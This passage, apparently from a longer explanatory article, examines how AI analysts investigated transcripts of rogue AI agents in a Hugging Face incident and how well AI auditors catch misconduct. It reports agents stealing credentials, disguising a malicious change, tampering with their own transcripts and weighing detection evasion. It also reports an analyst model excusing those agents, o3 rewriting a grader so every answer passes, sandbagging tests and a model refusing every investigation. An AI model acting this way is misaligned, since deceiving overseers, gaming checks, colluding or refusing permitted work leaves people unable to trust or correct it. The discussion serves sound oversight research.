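The analysts' work on timing was also easy to check. Most actions in the transcripts had no recorded time, so the analysts estimated one from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. To test the method, they hid known times and estimated them from the others. Half of the roughly 139,000 estimates were within about 12 seconds of the truth, and 99.8% were within five minutes. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the analysts' estimates agreed well with them. The method was much less accurate where clock readings were scarce,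 and one estimate was off by about nine hours.

### Mistakes in a thousand pages

The analysts produced well over a thousand pages. At two minutes a page, one person would need more than 33 hours just to read them, without checking anything. Much of the writing was hard to follow and did not highlight the most important findings. Wijk and colleagues could only spot-check it, and say that in practice they had to defer substantially to the analysts. They had no time to read much of what the analysts wrote about three of the twelve behaviours.

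The investigators caught some of the AI analysts' errors late. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect that other errors remain. They believe a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors they found. They also believe better prompts helped somewhat.

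Results also depended on how the analysts interpreted a question. One search found that at least 20% of agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches found around 50%, but they used looser criteria and counted some other ways of interfering with the scorer. A reader who sees only one of these percentages could easily miss how much it depends on the definition used.

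### Taking the suspect's side

The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In their main example, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private code projects and gave the change a harmless-looking description. The analyst's write-up did not clearly describe this as malicious and deceptive.

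The investigators then asked a second analyst to review the episode. It said the first analyst might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from "the board". This was the message board, so the approval came from other agents in the scheme. The second analyst added that, as far as the agent knew, the project's owner might also have approved. Albergotti compares this with excusing a bank robber because the other robbers agreed to the job.

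Wijk and colleagues did not see either analyst tell a straightforward lie, and found no specific evidence that either had played down the deception on purpose. A model's tendency to favour related models may have contributed. Or an analyst that reads one agent's reasoning at great length may adopt its assumptions, in which case a rival developer's model might do the same. The investigators describe no comparison with a rival's model, so the episode isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. It does show that asking a second copy of a model for its opinion can make an account less accurate.

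A lenient reading can also be correct. In another transcript, an agent considered loading some code in a "less suspicious" way. The investigators listed this among possible attempts to avoid human attention, but an analyst argued that the agent was thinking about an automated filter. Someone has to read the surrounding text to know whether the analyst understood the context or made an excuse for the agent, but the investigators were using analysts because they couldn't read all the text themselves.

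### An analyst that might deceive

The investigators also had no protection against an analyst that set out to mislead them. They were concerned because GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and because reading transcripts full of such cooperation might encourage it to collude again. They noticed no specific lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

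There was also earlier evidence against the model. In June, METR (2026) evaluated it on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model tested with the same set-up. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Cheating on a test is different from lying to an investigator, but an overseer who could choose any model would be unlikely to pick this one to look for cheating in others.

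The risk is greatest where the analysts reported finding little. For example, they concluded that agents only rarely and weakly considered how to avoid detection by people. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that OpenAI's own monitoring had so far found nothing notable, but this offers limited reassurance because the monitoring was unfinished and the report came from the company under review.

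### Transcripts that the agents had altered

Agents had altered parts of at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of the total. The alterations investigators found were obvious, small-scale tests. The agents' written reasoning about tampering was about a scorer they imagined, not people. Gans and Holden's model allows for such a response, because auditing can lead agents in the model to conceal a violation instead of avoiding it.

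An early search for deception missed the alterations. The investigators discovered them through follow-up work and then ran a dedicated search, which found the 96 cases but missed some others, including one by the agent that had started the message board. They also looked for subtler changes and found none. They can't rule out changes that left no trace, but think they would probably have seen some medium-severity cases if agents had progressed to making untraceable changes.

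The agents made much less effort to change their written reasoning, which they seem to have assumed the scorer would not read. Many commented in it on whether a test had worked, which must have made the alterations easier to find. An overseer can't count on future agents making the same assumption. METR argued in October that developers should treat the tools that record what AI systems do as security-critical infrastructure, according to its *Updates*.

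### Who set the terms

OpenAI chose the dates in scope, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The official period began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or how agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms.

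Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) criticised these arrangements, citing a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms, allowed data on only one week and limited other access. Representative Casar's office objected that giving "hand-picked investigators" six days of supervised access was not the same as releasing information publicly, and pointed out that the investigators could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Senator Hawley had opened an inquiry and complained that OpenAI had left many important details out of its report.

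Wijk and colleagues describe a more cooperative company. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, made nine researchers available for questions, and raised the limit on their use of the analysts from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. They took no payment apart from the credits. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report says so. They also admit to a conflict, because they worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their findings.

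Both accounts are consistent with the facts. The evidence for the chosen week was nearly complete by the end, so the more serious limits concern what lay outside that week. No analyst can report on transcripts that the overseer never receives. The party under review controlled the terms, as Gujarat's factories did when they chose and paid their auditors, although here the investigators risked losing future access rather than a fee.

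Readers of the published report depend on others even more than the investigators did. The private version had over 100 verbatim quotes from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. The investigators had to paraphrase any others they used. OpenAI has since given outsiders more time, at least for a different task. METR lists a three-week test of the company's internal monitoring, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses.

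### Testing auditors on labelled transcripts

Nobody knows what share of the misconduct in the Hugging Face transcripts GPT-5.6 Sol missed, because there is no complete list of it. Hall and Thompson had such a list for other transcripts. In October 2026, they repeated an earlier METR experiment with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The AI auditors read transcripts of agents working on METR's test tasks, in which human reviewers had already labelled the misconduct.

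They looked for reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task as intended, and sandbagging, which means hiding one's true abilities, for example by failing a test on purpose. When Hall and Thompson allowed the auditors to wrongly flag 5% of innocent transcripts, the best ones caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

Some cases were easy because the agent had described the cheating in its written reasoning. For example, OpenAI's o3 model changed the function that graded its work so that every answer would pass, and wrote that the official scorer would now count every submission as correct. All the auditors flagged it. Most of the sandbagging was artificial, since the experimenters had told models to sabotage tasks and then edited those instructions out of the models' reasoning. Agents that sandbag without instructions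 may leave different traces.

A false-positive rate of 5% produces many false alarms when misconduct is rare. Suppose agents complete 100,000 runs and misbehave in 1% of them. An auditor that catches 98% of the misconduct correctly flags 980 of the 1,000 bad runs. It also flags 5% of the 99,000 innocent runs, which adds 4,950 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six is real. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes nearly 1,500 hours.

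| Share of runs that are bad | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,800 | 4,500 | 69% |
| 1% | 980 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 4,995 | 2% |

The overseer could have a second auditor with the same error rates check every alarm. If its mistakes were independent of the first auditor's, about 960 true alarms and 248 false ones would remain, so about 80% of the remaining alarms would be real. But if it wrongly confirmed half of the false alarms, 2,475 false alarms would remain, and only 28% of the remaining alarms would be real.

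The attack was common among the Hugging Face agents, so most of the analysts' alarms about it were probably right. Rare behaviour was harder to identify accurately. When Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that had thought about alerting a human, they got ten results, of which only three to six were real. No agent went on to alert a human.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not yet suitable for catching nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. An overseer who knows an auditor's error rates can correct for them:

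share of bad runs = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (share of misconduct caught − false-positive rate)

In the example, the auditor flags 5.93% of runs, and (5.93 − 5) ÷ (98 − 5) gives the correct rate of 1%. But when misconduct is rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can distort the estimate. If the true false-positive rate were 4%, the auditor would flag only 4.94% of runs. An overseer who still assumed 5% would get an estimate slightly below zero and might conclude there was no misconduct. She therefore needs to measure the error rates on transcripts like her own, which means having people label a sample of them.

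### Repeating a human investigation

Investigators also have to decide what matters and explain what happened, which a test of alarms doesn't measure. *How good are slop-vestigators?* (2026) introduced MessageBoardAuditBench, a test of this work, in September. The title's term for AI investigators comes from Greenblatt, who had half-jokingly called the Hugging Face inquiry a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

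The test uses another incident, in which a swarm of AI agents had used an obscure German wiki as a message board. Human researchers had published a report on the incident and the wiki's records. The test draws on 38 findings from that report, each checked to confirm that an investigator could reach it from the records. Twelve models investigated the same records without web access. Each had up to two hours and could write at most 3,000 words. Another model, Claude Fable 5.1, compared the results with the human report. The combined score was based 70% on coverage of the 38 findings and 30% on how well the summary conveyed the main story.

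Claude Opus 5 had the best average score, at 51.5%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.6%. Findings that the grader judged half covered earned nothing. More time often helped. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 29% with ten minutes and 38.8% with thirty. GPT-6 Astra did worse than expected, at 38.4%, partly because it was bad at choosing what to include. When asked for a longer report, it covered another 6 percentage points of the findings. An overseer who reads only a short summary from such an analyst may therefore miss some of what it found.

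OpenAI's models were much less likely than other models to suggest that the agents came from an AI lab. To test whether they were protecting OpenAI, the researchers changed the records so that the swarm seemed to come from Anthropic. On average, OpenAI's models named the lab about as rarely as before. GPT-5.6 Sol did so somewhat more often when the evidence pointed to Anthropic (24% against 15%), but the researchers found no statistically significant evidence of loyalty to a particular lab. They put the chance of a deliberate cover-up at about 5%.

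A commenter suggested that GPT-6 Astra might have recognised its own writing style despite the changed names. The makers thought this unlikely but had not reworded the messages to test it. Caution about the source was also partly reasonable, since The Next Web describes the account names and internet addresses that pointed to OpenAI as suggestive but not conclusive. But an overseer needs to hear about a plausible suspect even without proof, and some weaker models from other developers did mention the possibility. Asking the analyst directly whether the agents could have come from a lab may be enough to bring it up, since the makers expect models to answer such narrow questions well.

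The test leaves out some of the hardest parts of the Hugging Face investigation. The models received a fixed set of records, so they never had to notice that transcripts were missing, ask for more, or work out which ones agents had altered. The test's makers suspect current models are not good at asking for information. In the Hugging Face case, human investigators pressed OpenAI for more data, although AI analysts did the tracing that showed how much was missing.

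Fable 5.1 refused every investigation in the test, and Opus 5 handed over to the weaker Opus 4.8 partway through every two-hour run. Hall and Thompson could not get Fable 5 or Opus 5 to label transcripts, though they think different instructions might have worked. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards against hacking also caused problems for Wijk and colleagues until OpenAI switched the safeguards off. An overseer who wants to use a rival developer's model as her analyst may need that developer's help.

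### Whether the analysts were worth using

Albergotti argues that people often expect to counter rogue AI with other AI, and that this idea "just got a real-world test, and came up short". His main evidence is that the analysts sympathized with the agents they were investigating. He calls for much more investment in tools for overseeing AI, possibly with government support.

Wijk and colleagues reported that sympathy themselves but reached a different conclusion. They are less confident in their account than they would be for a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand, but they judge that the work would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time they had. More time would have helped them check the analysts, though three people each reading a novel's length of transcripts a day would still have needed about nine years to finish.

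The investigators have the better case for using AI analysts, because otherwise they would have read a tiny fraction of the transcripts and relied on OpenAI's account of most of the rest. They also might not have known that their first collection was missing most of the relevant activity. Albergotti is right that the analysts could not be trusted to judge the agents' conduct. Reports that agents rarely tried to deceive people deserve the least confidence, because an analyst that overlooked deception would have reported the same thing.

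The investigators could have tested that weakness by adding invented passages of deception to copies of some transcripts and counting how many GPT-5.6 Sol reported and how many it excused. They could have run the same test on a rival's model, if one would do the work, though a model that recognised the passages as invented could still have passed.
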